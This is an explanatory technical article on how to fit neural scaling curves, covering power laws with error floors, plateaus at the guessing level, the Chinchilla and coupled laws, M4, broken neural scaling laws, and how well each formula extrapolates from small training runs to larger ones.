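# Fitting the full shape of neural scaling curves: plateaus, breaks and extrapolation from small runs

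## The three regions of a scaling curve

A neural scaling curve shows how a neural network's error changes as developers increase the number of training examples, the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) or the compute (the total arithmetic used in training). Each point normally comes from a separate training run. The error can be the percentage of wrong answers or a loss, a score that penalises the network for giving the right answer a low probability. The most common loss is cross-entropy.

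Large training runs are expensive, so developers train several small networks, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the error of a larger run. Over a wide middle range, the error often falls along a power law, which has only two constants. The curve is harder to fit at its ends, where it flattens. A network with very little data does no better than guessing, and with enough data the error levels off near a minimum it cannot get below. Some curves also change slope partway along.

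### Power laws and exponents

With y for the error and x for the scale, a pure power law is

y = b x^(-c)

The constant b sets the height of the curve, and the exponent c sets its steepness. Several papers write the exponent as a negative number, but the meaning is the same. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) call this power law M1 in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log b − c log x, which is a straight line with slope −c when plotted on log-log axes. Researchers use these axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, for that reason.

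Multiplying x by some factor k multiplies the error by k^(-c). For word-level language models, which predict the next word of a text, one large study measured an exponent of 0.0656. At that value, doubling the data cuts the loss by about 4.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.0656), or about 39,000, times as much data. For image classification the same study found an exponent of 0.309, so halving the error takes only about 9.4 times as much data. When the exponent is small, a small error in measuring it greatly changes the estimate of how much data is needed. If the true value for word models were 0.0756, the factor of 39,000 would drop to about 9,600.

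### What a floor does to the line

M1 has an obvious defect, which is that it lets the error fall to zero. The usual repair adds a constant, the floor y_inf, for the error that remains however large x becomes:

y = y_inf + b x^(-c)

In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues credit Cortes and co-workers with first applying this form, M2, to multilayer networks in 1994. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that forecasts for language-model pretraining are still based on a version with one power-law term for parameters and another for data.

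The error floor makes the curve flatten on a log-log plot, which is called saturation. For example, if y = 0.1 + x^(-0.5), the part of the error above the floor falls with an exponent c of 0.5 everywhere. The plot shows the total error, though, and its local slope is c multiplied by the share of the error that lies above the floor. At x = 100 the error is 0.2, half of it floor, so the slope is 0.25. At x = 10,000 the error is 0.11, nearly all of it floor, and the slope has dropped to 0.045. A straight line through those two points would give an exponent of 0.13 and predict an error of 0.06 at x = 1,000,000, where the true value is 0.101.

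The same thing happens with real networks. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted loss against parameter count, with and without a floor, for six models from Pythia, a public series of language models of different sizes. Leaving out the floor almost halved the exponent and made the mean squared error of the fit nearly ten times larger. They conclude that a correct scaling curve should look curved on a log-log plot, and that published straight-line fits probably understate the exponent. Subtracting the floor before fitting a line is difficult because it requires a very accurate value for the floor, which usually has to come from the fit itself.

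### The Baidu measurements of 2017

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu Research measured the exponents for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The work used about 50 years of GPU time.

For each domain, they took a leading architecture and a large dataset, shuffled the data, and cut training subsets that spanned two to three orders of magnitude, each roughly twice the size of the last. They evaluated every model in a domain on the same validation set. On the smallest subset, they searched a grid of model sizes for the one with the lowest validation loss. For each larger subset, they projected the best model size from the earlier results and searched around it, in most cases varying batch size and learning rate as well. The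 curve joins the lowest loss found at each data size, so a point is too high if the search missed a better model.

| Domain | Network | Error measure | Exponent c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (German to English) | LSTM with attention | Wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Word language models | LSTM, recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.066 to 0.070 |
| Character language models | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.094 |
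| Image classification (ImageNet) | ResNet | Top-1 error | 0.309 |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | ResNet | Cross-entropy | 0.350 |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2, attention model | Wrong characters | 0.296 to 0.299 |

LSTMs and recurrent highway networks read a sequence one step at a time, and ResNets are deep image networks. Top-1 error counts an answer as wrong unless the network's first choice is right. When Hestness and colleagues scored the same image models by top-5 error, which accepts the right class among the first five choices, the exponent rose to 0.488. The exponent therefore depends on the error measure as well as the task.

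Their most influential claim was that better architectures and optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) shift a curve down without steepening it. Recurrent highway networks and LSTMs differ considerably in structure, but their curves for word prediction were nearly identical. For character prediction, the optimizer Adam lowered the whole curve by about 5% compared with plain stochastic gradient descent, but the exponents were nearly the same (0.095 and 0.094). At those exponents, a 5% drop has the same effect as training on about 1.7 times as many examples, at any dataset size.

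Larger translation experiments gave consistent results. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained on up to 512 million sentence pairs and found that the same exponent fit transformers of several shapes, a transformer-LSTM hybrid and noisier data. However, back-translated text, which is produced by another translation model, could lower the exponent considerably.

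More recent work has found architectural changes that do steepen the curve. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, compared a standard transformer with one that gains layers partway through training. To reach the same loss, the standard model needed 1.30 times the compute at 10^18 operations and 1.55 times at 10^20. If the curve had only shifted, that ratio would have stayed the same. They then trained the growing model at eight times the largest compute in the fit, and its loss was slightly below the forecast. Another of their variants lost its steeper slope when trained with settings tuned for the standard transformer, which may be why earlier comparisons missed such effects.

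The optimizer may also affect the exponent. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured exponents of about 0.31 for one optimizer and 0.12 for another in a simplified regression model, though they leave open whether the gap carries over to large language models. Neither result directly contradicts the 2017 measurements, because the three studies scaled different things: one scaled compute, the other model size, and Baidu scaled data. But the claim that architecture only shifts the curve now seems to describe the changes people had tried and is unlikely to hold in general.

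### How good the evidence is for each region

Hestness and colleagues summarized their curves in a sketch with three regions: a small-data region where models do no better than guessing, a power-law region, and an irreducible-error region where error stops falling. The evidence is stronger for some of these regions than for others.

The left-hand plateau is clear on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A model that guesses evenly among the classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, about 6.9, and a top-1 error of 99.9%. These values are the guessing level, y_0, and the ResNets stayed close to them with fewer than roughly 25 training images per class. Neither M1 nor M2 can reproduce this plateau, because both rise without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Rosenfeld's joint formula of 2019 and the form M4 were early attempts to include it. The Baidu group also saw badly initialised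 or badly tuned models stuck at the guessing level on datasets large enough for a well-tuned model to learn from, so a flat start does not always mean too little data.

The middle region appeared in every domain they tested. No real task in the study reached the right-hand region, and they confirmed the lower bound only on toy problems. They drew this region on the general grounds that some inputs are ambiguous even to a perfect predictor (statisticians call the resulting minimum error the Bayes error) and some labels are wrong.

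Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, extrapolated the 2017 curves to accuracy targets that experts considered desirable. They projected that speech recognition would need 33 times more data than the best systems of the day used, and character language models 971 times more. The projections used M1, which has no floor, but the language targets lay near estimated lower bounds on the entropy of English, where a floor should have a noticeable effect. If a curve is flattening, reaching a target takes more data than a straight-line extrapolation predicts, so those multiples are probably too low.

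### Two causes of a plateau on the right

A curve can level off because the data are noisy or because the model is too small to benefit from more data, and the two plateaus look alike on a plot.

The speech experiments isolate the second cause. Hestness and colleagues trained Deep Speech 2 at several fixed sizes on growing amounts of audio. The model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off near 170 hours and the one with 6 million near 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the best-model trend for much longer. All of them learned from the same recordings, so noise in the data cannot explain why the small ones levelled off first. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) explicitly separates a saturation level that depends on model size from an irreducible one that depends on the dataset.

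Translation shows how this affects the exponent. For two LSTM models of fixed size, with 17 and 48 million parameters, M2 fitted the measurements to within 0.6%, with exponents of 0.360 and 0.300. When the Baidu group instead took the best model at each data size, the exponent was only about 0.128. The fixed-size exponents measure how fast the error approaches each model's own floor, which does not change as data is added. The best-model exponent measures how fast the total error falls along a longer, straighter line, because the models grow with the data and the capacity floor keeps dropping. Exponents from the two kinds of fit are therefore not comparable.

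The practical way to tell the causes apart is to train a larger model on the same data. If the error drops, capacity was the limit. Bansal and colleagues describe a data-limited regime, in which a larger model hardly helps, and a capacity-limited regime, in which most of the available improvement comes from a larger model.

Poor tuning can look like either cause. The Baidu word models began to drift above their power law at 10% of the full dataset, and the character models at 2%. Larger batches and higher learning rates closed much of the gap, so the apparent start of a plateau was largely an optimization problem.

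### Fitting a curve and predicting with it

A formula can fit every measured point closely and still predict larger runs poorly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of image network, on subsets of a private Google collection of 300 million images. They measured its error on ImageNet after showing it ten labelled examples per class, then fitted M2 to the results for up to 500 million images seen (repeats included). Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 were almost identical over that range, because changes in the floor and height compensated for changes in the exponent. An exponent of 0.24 gave the best fit, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for runs of one to two billion images.

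They argue that researchers should therefore judge a scaling law by its extrapolation error, the error on runs larger than any in the fit, and hold out some large runs to measure it. Even when the formula is right, uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast range as the target gets further from the pilot runs on a logarithmic scale. Having to estimate the floor as well widens it further. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with synthetic runs.

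The usual yardstick is the root mean squared log error, or RMSLE. For N held-out runs with measured errors y_i and predicted errors ŷ_i,

RMSLE = sqrt( (1/N) Σ (log y_i − log ŷ_i)² )

RMSLE measures relative error because it compares logarithms. Predicting 1.0 when the truth is 0.99 gives an RMSLE of about 0.01, and so does predicting 0.1 when the truth is 0.099. When the RMSLE is small, it approximates the percentage error, so 0.01 means roughly 1% off. The approximation is poor for large values. For example, the straight-line prediction of 0.06 for a true value of 0.101 is 40% too low but has an RMSLE of about 0.5.

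Including the floor makes extrapolation more accurate, at least for language modelling. Caballero and colleagues report extrapolation errors for five language models with between 17 million and 1.07 billion parameters, each trained on increasing amounts of data. M1, which has no floor, had an RMSLE of 0.006 to 0.017. M2, which has one, had an RMSLE of 0.0003 to 0.0017, ten to twenty times smaller. The test was mild, however, because the held-out points extended to at most twice the largest x used in the fit.

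## Formulas with a plateau at each end

A formula for the whole curve has to describe two plateaus, one at the level of random guessing when x is small and one at a floor when x is large. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed such a formula in 2019 that uses both the number of training examples n and the number of parameters m.

### Building the 2019 formula

They began with five properties that the error should have:

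1. With almost no data or almost no parameters, the error equals the guessing level y_0.
2. On a fixed dataset, a larger model lowers the error along a power law until it levels off, at a height that depends on n.
3. For a fixed model, more data lowers the error in the same way, and the final height depends on m.
4. Some error is intrinsic to the dataset and never goes away.
5. The error changes smoothly and never rises as n or m grows.

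Suppose the model grows without limit on a fixed dataset. The error settles at a height that depends only on n, and this height must itself fall as a power law in n, since a very large model still improves with data in that way. The same argument works with data and model exchanged. A sum of two power laws and a constant satisfies both conditions:

g = a n^(-α) + b m^(-β) + c_inf

A more general version lets a and α vary with m, and b and β with n, but Rosenfeld and colleagues kept them all constant. For a model of fixed size, only the first term changes as data is added, so the sum of the other two sets the height where its curve levels off. This leveling off is the capacity plateau of the small Baidu speech models.

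The sum g rises without limit as n or m shrinks, which violates the first property. To cap it, they put g inside an envelope. They wrote the envelope with a complex number, as y = y_0 |g / (g − iη)|, but it simplifies to

y = y_0 g / sqrt(g² + η²)

The constant η sets where the curve leaves the left-hand plateau. When g is much larger than η, the error is close to y_0. At g = η it is 71% of y_0, and when g is much smaller than η it is roughly y_0 g/η, so it follows the power laws in g. Multiplying a, b, c_inf and η by the same number does not change the predicted error, so they set a = 1 and fitted five constants. For K equally common classes, y_0 is (K − 1)/K.

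They say they chose this envelope purely for convenience and could replace it with another, so the shape of the left-hand bend has much less support than the core. The envelope also assumes the same guessing level for tiny models and tiny datasets. This is doubtful for language, where a tiny model with plenty of text can still learn which words are common. For the language datasets, they fitted the guessing level, y_0, as a sixth constant. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the fitted value was 6.60, far below the 12.5 that guessing uniformly among its 270,000 words would give.

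### Predicting large runs from small ones

The word "constructive" in the paper's title refers to how the networks grow. Hestness and colleagues had searched for the best model at every data size, which takes a lot of compute for large datasets. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead fixed a rule in advance. In most experiments, they widened the layers by a common factor and changed nothing else. Once the model size m is chosen, the rule specifies the whole network, so each predicted error comes with a specific network that should reach it.

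They tested the formula on six image datasets and three language datasets, training 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size on each. On ImageNet, the largest model had 4,096 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the largest training set had 64 times as many images as the smallest. When they fitted the formula to 90% of the combinations and predicted the rest, the mean relative error was below 1% on every dataset, with a standard deviation below 5%.

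For the extrapolation test, they fitted only models with at most 1/16 of the full parameter count, trained on at most 1/8 of the data. They then predicted the results of the runs that exceeded both limits. The mean error was 4.5% on ImageNet and 0.5% on WikiText-103. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these means, so the standard deviations of 4.7% and 1.7% matter as much. Only six combinations of model and data size per dataset exceeded both limits, but the largest used about 128 times the compute of any run in the fit, a much larger extrapolation than in most later tests.

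The forecasts were poor when the small runs were still near the guessing level, because the flat part of a curve contains almost no information about the slope that follows it. This happened with several of the smaller image datasets.

These experiments all held the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the strength of regularization) fixed. This saves computation, but a setting that suits a small network may not suit a large one, so the fitted exponents and floors describe a particular training recipe. On one dataset of human actions, the largest models began to overfit and their error rose slightly, which the formula cannot reproduce.

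There is some reason to doubt the fitted right-hand plateau too. In four of the six image fits, c_inf is below 10^-8, so the curve effectively has no floor. On ImageNet the fitted constants imply a floor of about 19% top-1 error. The exact floor is y_0 c_inf / sqrt(c_inf² + η²), which the paper shortens to y_0 c_inf/η. This approximation is accurate only when c_inf is small compared with η. For Penn Treebank, a small set of news text, it gives a loss of 4.9, while the exact formula gives 3.8.

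Even a clear plateau may be higher than the irreducible error. In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) used one network to label images and trained other networks on those labels. The labels contained no noise, and the larger networks could in principle have matched the first network's labels perfectly, but their error still levelled off well above zero.

### The largest useful model

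The formula also gives a rough answer to a practical question: how large a model is worth training when the data is limited? A larger model stops helping once its term in g is small compared with the data term. If the data term should be T times the model term, then n^(-α) = T b m^(-β), and solving for m gives

m = (bT)^(1/β) n^(α/β)

With α = β = 0.5, b = 1 and T = 10, this is m = 100n. At that size the model term is (100n)^(-0.5), a tenth of the data term, and removing it would reduce their sum by only 9%. The result depends heavily on the threshold because m is proportional to T² here, so T = 3 gives m = 9n. It also depends on measuring n and m in the units used for the fit.

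Rosenfeld and colleagues used the same core to divide a compute budget between m and n. If training compute is proportional to mn, the values that reach a given error with the least compute satisfy α n^(-α) = β b m^(-β). With the constants above, this gives n = m.

### The additive core in language models

This kind of budgeting became the main use of the additive core. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used it to decide how large to make Chinchilla, a language model, and how much text to train it on. The Chinchilla law is

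y = y_inf + a n^(-α) + b m^(-β)

where n now counts tokens, the word fragments that language models read. It is Rosenfeld's core without the envelope, and so has no left-hand plateau.

Fitting even these five constants can go wrong. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the original Chinchilla procedure ran an optimizer from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The optimizer had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had biased the predictions further. Confidence intervals as narrow as the reported ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. A corrected fit agreed with the two other methods in the Chinchilla paper.

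More seriously, adding the model-size and data terms makes their effects independent. Under the Chinchilla law, going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a tiny model as for a huge one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by training models of five sizes repeatedly on each of four small datasets. The benefit of more data grew with model size. They proposed a law that couples the two terms. On the largest dataset, which they held out of the fit, the new law's prediction error was about a fifth of the Chinchilla law's (0.006 against 0.031).

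Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found the same interaction in ordinary pretraining. Their formula adds one constant, the exponent k:

y = y_inf + (a n^(-α) + b m^(-β))^k

When k = 1, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. When k is below 1, adding data lowers the loss more if the model is larger, and adding parameters lowers it more if there is more data. For example, if k = 0.4 and more data cuts the data term from 3 to 1, the loss falls by 0.31 when the model term is 3, but by 0.42 when a larger model has brought the model term down to 1. This partly returns to a 2020 formula by Kaplan and colleagues, which also coupled the two terms but tied their exponents together.

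Their main data came from Farseer, a public collection of 404 training runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For the test closest to how developers use these laws, they sorted runs into 14 groups, each with a fixed number of tokens per parameter. They held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in total, and fitted each law once to the remaining runs from all the groups together. The mean absolute error on the held-out runs was 2.34% for the Chinchilla law and 0.60% for the coupled law. Fitting a separate power law to each group gave 0.99%.

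The improvement varies between tests. On seven Farseer runs beyond the fitted range in both model size and data, the coupled law did only slightly better than the Chinchilla law (2.31% against 2.46%). On the original Chinchilla measurements, where k was about 0.77, it was slightly better at extrapolating to more data and slightly worse at extrapolating to larger models. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in hyperparameter tuning may partly explain why the coupling varies between datasets.

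Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the formula in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They fitted both laws to models of up to 0.98 billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.7 billion. The root mean squared error was 0.0056 for the coupled law and 0.0174 for the additive one. Their k was 0.41, the same as on the full Farseer grid. These results are good evidence that the coupling is real, though the 1.7-billion-parameter model was less than twice the size of the largest model used in the fit.

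The extra exponent k makes the floor harder to interpret. On Farseer, the fitted floor y_inf dropped from 0.45 under the additive Chinchilla law to 0.03 under the coupled one. A small k makes the power-law part fade more slowly, so the coupled law can fit bending that the additive law fits with a floor. Videau and colleagues had no runs large enough to separate the two explanations, so they do not conclude that the true floor is near zero.

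The choice of pilot runs also matters. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, n is a fixed multiple of m, and both terms become powers of m. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that the terms are then hard to separate in a fit, and that an interaction term makes this worse. The runs need to include small models with a lot of data and larger models with little. Videau and colleagues fitted their law using only such runs, with about a tenth of the compute of the full Farseer grid, and its accuracy was close to that of a Chinchilla law fitted to the full grid.

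### M3 and M4

Language-model developers could leave the left-hand plateau out of their formulas because their runs are usually well past it. On other tasks, leaving it out can distort the fit. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier on artificial data, with 20% of the labels flipped so that the true error floor was 0.2. M2, the power law with a floor, recovered the right behaviour only after they discarded the smallest training sets, where the classifier was close to guessing or just starting to improve.

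An existing alternative, M3, does not solve this in the version they used:

y = b (1/x + d)^c

This formula has a floor of b d^c but still rises without limit as x approaches zero. The text of Caballero and colleagues' paper instead gives M3 as y = y_inf + b (x + d)^(-c), which stays finite at x = 0 and begins to fall noticeably once x is comparable to d, so it has a plateau on the left. Their table of derivatives uses a third version, closer to the first. They took their M3 scores from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, so the scores are presumably for the formula displayed above.

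Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derived M4 from three requirements. The curve should be S-shaped, so that points near the guessing level do not ruin the fit. It should approach a power law above a floor when x is large. And it should include M2 as a special case, so that it can still fit data that follow M2 throughout.

For the S-shape, they wrote the error as a weighted average of the guessing level and the floor:

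y = (w y_0 + y_inf) / (1 + w)

The weight w must be very large when x is small and approach zero when x is large. Choosing w = b x^(-c) achieves this and also gives the required power law. Rearranging the average yields (y − y_inf)/(y_0 − y) = b x^(-c). The last step adds an adjustable exponent α, unrelated to the α in Rosenfeld's core:

(y − y_inf) / (y_0 − y)^α = b x^(-c)

When α = 0, the denominator is 1 and the formula becomes M2, y = y_inf + b x^(-c). The table shows M4 with y_0 = 0.9, y_inf = 0.1, α = 1, b = 100 and c = 0.5, alongside the M2 curve it approaches at large x, y = 0.1 + 80 x^(-0.5).

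| x | M4 | M2 with the same tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 0.83 | 8.10 |
| 10^4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10^6 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 10^8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

An error rate of 8.10 is impossible. When M2 is fitted to points near the guessing level, it can avoid such values only if the exponent or the floor is distorted.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes α as controlling how closely the curve follows y_0 at first. Near the plateau, the improvement y_0 − y grows in proportion to x^(c/α). With c = 0.5 and α = 1, ten times as much data multiplies that small improvement by about 3. With α = 0.25, it multiplies it by 100, so the curve stays flat for longer and then drops suddenly. Rosenfeld's envelope has no parameter like α. Solving it for g gives g/η = y / sqrt(y_0² − y²), which behaves much like M4 with α fixed at one half.

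The flexibility helps in practice. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues removed α, leaving the plain weighted average, the extrapolation error on ImageNet rose by factors of about 1.6 to 4.4 for all six networks they tried.

M4 has no general expression for y in terms of x, so drawing the curve requires either computing x from chosen values of y or solving for y numerically. M4 also cannot describe an error that falls, rises and falls again, because each y corresponds to only one x.

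### The 2022 benchmark

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared the four formulas on 92 tasks. For each task, they fitted each formula to the lower part of the curve and measured its RMSLE on the rest.

| Domain | Tasks | Most accurate extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | M4 on more than 70% of tasks |
| Machine translation | 5 | M4 on four, M3 on one |
| Language-model loss | 5 | M4 and M2 nearly level |
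| BIG-Bench language tasks | 10 | M3 and M4 level, ahead of M1 and M2 |

The image tasks measure the downstream performance of six networks trained on Google's private image collection. Each network classified pictures from four other datasets after seeing 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. This gives 72 curves, but they come from only six networks, and the 5-, 10- and 25-example curves for one dataset are closely related. The 70% figure is therefore weaker evidence than 72 independent tasks would provide.

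On language-model loss, M4 had the lower error for three of the five model sizes and M2 for the other two, mostly by less than the margin of error. This is expected if those curves had already left the guessing level, since M4 can then reduce to M2. The BIG-Bench curves, which track one model on five tasks with one or two worked examples, were noisier. M3 was far better than M4 on questions about dates, but M4 was better on two-example versions of several other tasks.

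The image and language-model tests extrapolate only from half the largest scale to the largest. The translation tests also extrapolate over a single doubling, and each has only one held-out point, at 512 million sentence pairs. Two formulas can agree closely over one doubling and diverge over the next ten, so the ranking mainly shows which formula best predicts the curve just beyond the fitted data. BNSL, a later formula, scored better on the same image tasks.

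### Do larger models have steeper curves?

The fits are also relevant to the 2017 claim that better architectures lower a curve without steepening it. In all three families of image networks, the larger model had the steeper exponent, whether the fit used M2 or M4. For language models, by contrast, exponents were around 1/3 and became smaller as the models grew. The two fixed-size translation models in the Baidu study had shown the same pattern.

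These results do not directly refute the 2017 claim, because they come from networks of fixed size, whereas Hestness and colleagues used the best model at each data size. The image exponents also describe performance on a downstream task, and the vision-transformer example shows that a fit can leave such exponents uncertain.

They do conflict with the additive core, in which every model size shares the same data exponent and only the plateau moves. The coupled law could explain the language result. When k is below 1, a small model's curve approaches its plateau with exponent α, while a large model that is still far from its plateau improves with a smaller exponent, closer to αk. The coupled law would not explain the image result, where the trend is reversed.

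## Formulas with breaks between power laws

In M1 to M4, the error never rises as x grows, but measured errors sometimes do. In double descent, the error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets larger. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, place the peak roughly where the network has as many parameters as there are training examples. They saw no peak in their own experiments and suggest two reasons. They recorded the best validation loss reached during training, which suppresses the peak, and the peak is often narrow enough to fall between the model sizes on a widely spaced grid.

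M1, M2 and M3 also have no inflection point on linear axes. Their curves are steepest at the smallest x and flatten from there, so unlike M4, they cannot fit a task such as four-digit addition, where the error barely changes at first and then drops quickly.

### The broken neural scaling law

Caballero and colleagues took their formula from astrophysics, where smoothly broken power laws are common. Their broken neural scaling law, or BNSL, is

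y = y_inf + b x^(-c_0) ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(-c_i f_i)

The product runs over i from 1 to n, where n is now the number of breaks. When x is much smaller than d_i, the bracket is close to 1 and has no effect. When x is much larger, the 1 no longer matters, f_i cancels, and the factor becomes (x/d_i)^(-c_i), which is another power law. The constants have these meanings:

- y_inf is the floor, and b sets the height of the curve.
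- c_0 is the exponent of the first segment. For a curve that starts at the guessing level, c_0 = 0 and b = y_0 − y_inf.
- d_i is the value of x at which break i occurs.
- c_i is the change in exponent at that break, so the exponent afterwards is c_0 + c_1 + … + c_i.
- f_i sets the width of the break. The exponent goes from 10% to 90% of its change while x grows by a factor of 81^(f_i), which is 81 for f_i = 1 and about 1.6 for f_i = 0.1.

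The formula has three constants plus three for each break, so with n breaks it has 3n + 3. With no breaks, it is M2. With one break, setting c_0 = 0 and f_1 = 1/c_1 gives M4 with α = 1.

The change c_i can be negative, and the error rises if the total exponent becomes negative. Double descent therefore needs two breaks. For example, c_0 = 0.3, c_1 = −0.5 and c_2 = 0.6 give successive exponents of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. Caballero and colleagues fitted a two-break curve of this kind to translation models of increasing width.

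The input x can be any quantity that grows as models improve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, for instance, uses a one-break BNSL to predict the error on a task from the pretraining loss. Loss falls as models improve, so x is a constant divided by the loss.

### A worked example

With y_inf = 0, b = 1, c_0 = 0.1, c_1 = 0.4 and d_1 = 10^6, the exponent changes from 0.1 to 0.5 at x = 10^6.

| x | First power law alone | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Wide break (f = 1) |
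|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.397 |
| 10^5 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.304 |
| 10^6 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.190 |
| 10^7 | 0.200 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| 10^8 | 0.158 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

At 10^8, the first power law predicts more than six times the true error. If the break is sharp, runs up to 10^5 do not reveal this, because the curve differs from the first power law by less than one part in a billion over that range. If the break is wide, the curve is already about 4% below the first power law at 10^5, which careful measurements could detect.

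Even then, the early points do little to locate the break. Suppose a wide break lies at 2 × 10^6 and changes the exponent by 0.8. Up to 10^5, this curve stays within about 0.1% of the one in the table, but at 10^8 its error is 0.007, compared with 0.025 for the curve in the table. A small early dip could therefore come from a moderate break nearby or a larger one further away.

### How the fit works

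Caballero and colleagues first search a coarse grid of values for all the constants, then use the best grid point to start a least-squares fit on the logarithm of the error. For numerical stability, the fit uses log(y + 1) instead of log y, where y is the error. This gives less weight to relative misses where the error is small. A 10% miss at an error of 0.1 counts for about a fifth as much, before squaring, as a 10% miss at 0.8. The largest runs usually have the smallest errors, so relative misses count least at the points closest to the forecast.

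The number of breaks cannot be chosen by the same least-squares fit, because adding a break can always reduce the error on the fitted points. One method is to set aside the last few points available for fitting, fit curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keep the number that best predicts the points set aside. This choice does not use the runs reserved for the final test.

The same method can be used to decide whether to discard early points. If a curve has a sharp break followed by a wide one, the points before the sharp break may not help with extrapolation, and cropping them leaves a simpler curve with one break. But early points are sometimes essential. In one of the paper's distillation examples, where a small model learns from a larger one, only one fitted point lies beyond the last break, which is too few to determine a slope.

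### Results on the 2022 benchmark

Caballero and colleagues tested BNSL on the 92 tasks that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had assembled. The table gives the share of tasks on which each formula extrapolated best.

| Domain | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72 tasks) | 2.78% | 4.17% | 9.72% | 13.89% | 69.44% |
| Language (20 tasks) | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 75% |

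The advantage is clearest on ImageNet, where BNSL was best on 15 of 18 curves. For the larger ResNet with 25 labelled examples per class, BNSL had an RMSLE of 0.005, compared with 0.033 for M4. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, another formula beat BNSL on 9 of 18 curves. Five of those nine came from MLP mixers, image networks that use neither convolution nor attention. For the smaller mixer with 25 examples per class, even a pure power law did better than BNSL, with an RMSLE of 0.083 compared with 0.193. A plausible reason is that BNSL has at least six constants, so it can fit noise in the small runs.

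Win counts don't reflect the size of such misses. Averaged over all 72 image tasks, the published errors are about 0.032 for BNSL and 0.042 for M4, a much smaller lead for BNSL than in the share of tasks won (69% to 14%).

BNSL's lead over M4 also depends on who does the fitting. When *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* repeated the comparison, M4's average error was still 0.0415, but BNSL's rose to 0.0406. On ImageNet, BNSL's error doubled from about 0.006 to 0.012, though it was still lower than M4's. BNSL has more constants, which gives the optimizer more poor solutions it can end up in, and the original scores may reflect unusually careful fitting.

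The same comparison also tested the five formulas on 192 training curves from large language models and 16 double-descent curves. BNSL was the least accurate on the language-model curves, with an RMSLE of 0.100 against 0.041 for M4 and 0.073 for a pure power law. It was the most accurate on the double-descent curves, with 0.047 against 0.091 for M4. It still fails on double descent when the fitted points end while the error is rising, because it extrapolates the rise indefinitely, whereas in practice the error nearly always comes down again.

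For the pretraining loss of language models, breaks add very little. The model with 453 million parameters is typical:

| Formula | RMSLE |
|---|---|
| M1 | 0.0165 |
| M2 | 0.00074 |
| M4 | 0.00074 |
| BNSL | 0.00059 |

The floor again accounts for most of the gain over M1, and the scores of M2 and BNSL differ by about their margins of error. On the smallest of the five language models, M2 was more accurate than BNSL.

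### Can BNSL fit anything?

"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" acknowledges that BNSL can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. Each break adds a smooth bend on log-log axes, so extra breaks let the formula follow more complicated shapes. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the network follows a series of power laws. Choosing how many breaks to use and how many early points to crop gives the fit further freedom.

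"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" answers the charge that BNSL only describes data after the fact by judging the formula on extrapolation. Every plot in the paper includes held-out points at larger x than any point in the fit, and a curve that only matched the small runs should miss them. The paper also finds that a few breaks are usually enough. This is a good answer, and the benchmark results support it.

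The benchmark mostly tests extrapolation over a single doubling of scale, and it mixes two teams' fitting procedures because the scores for M1 to M4 came from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. Some of the longer extrapolations also rest on few points. For tasks from the GPT-3 paper, Caballero and colleagues fitted seven model sizes and predicted an eighth more than ten times larger. Even a one-break curve has six constants, only one fewer than the number of points fitted. They present these tasks as examples where results vary little between training runs, and say that many other tasks would need considerably more than seven points.

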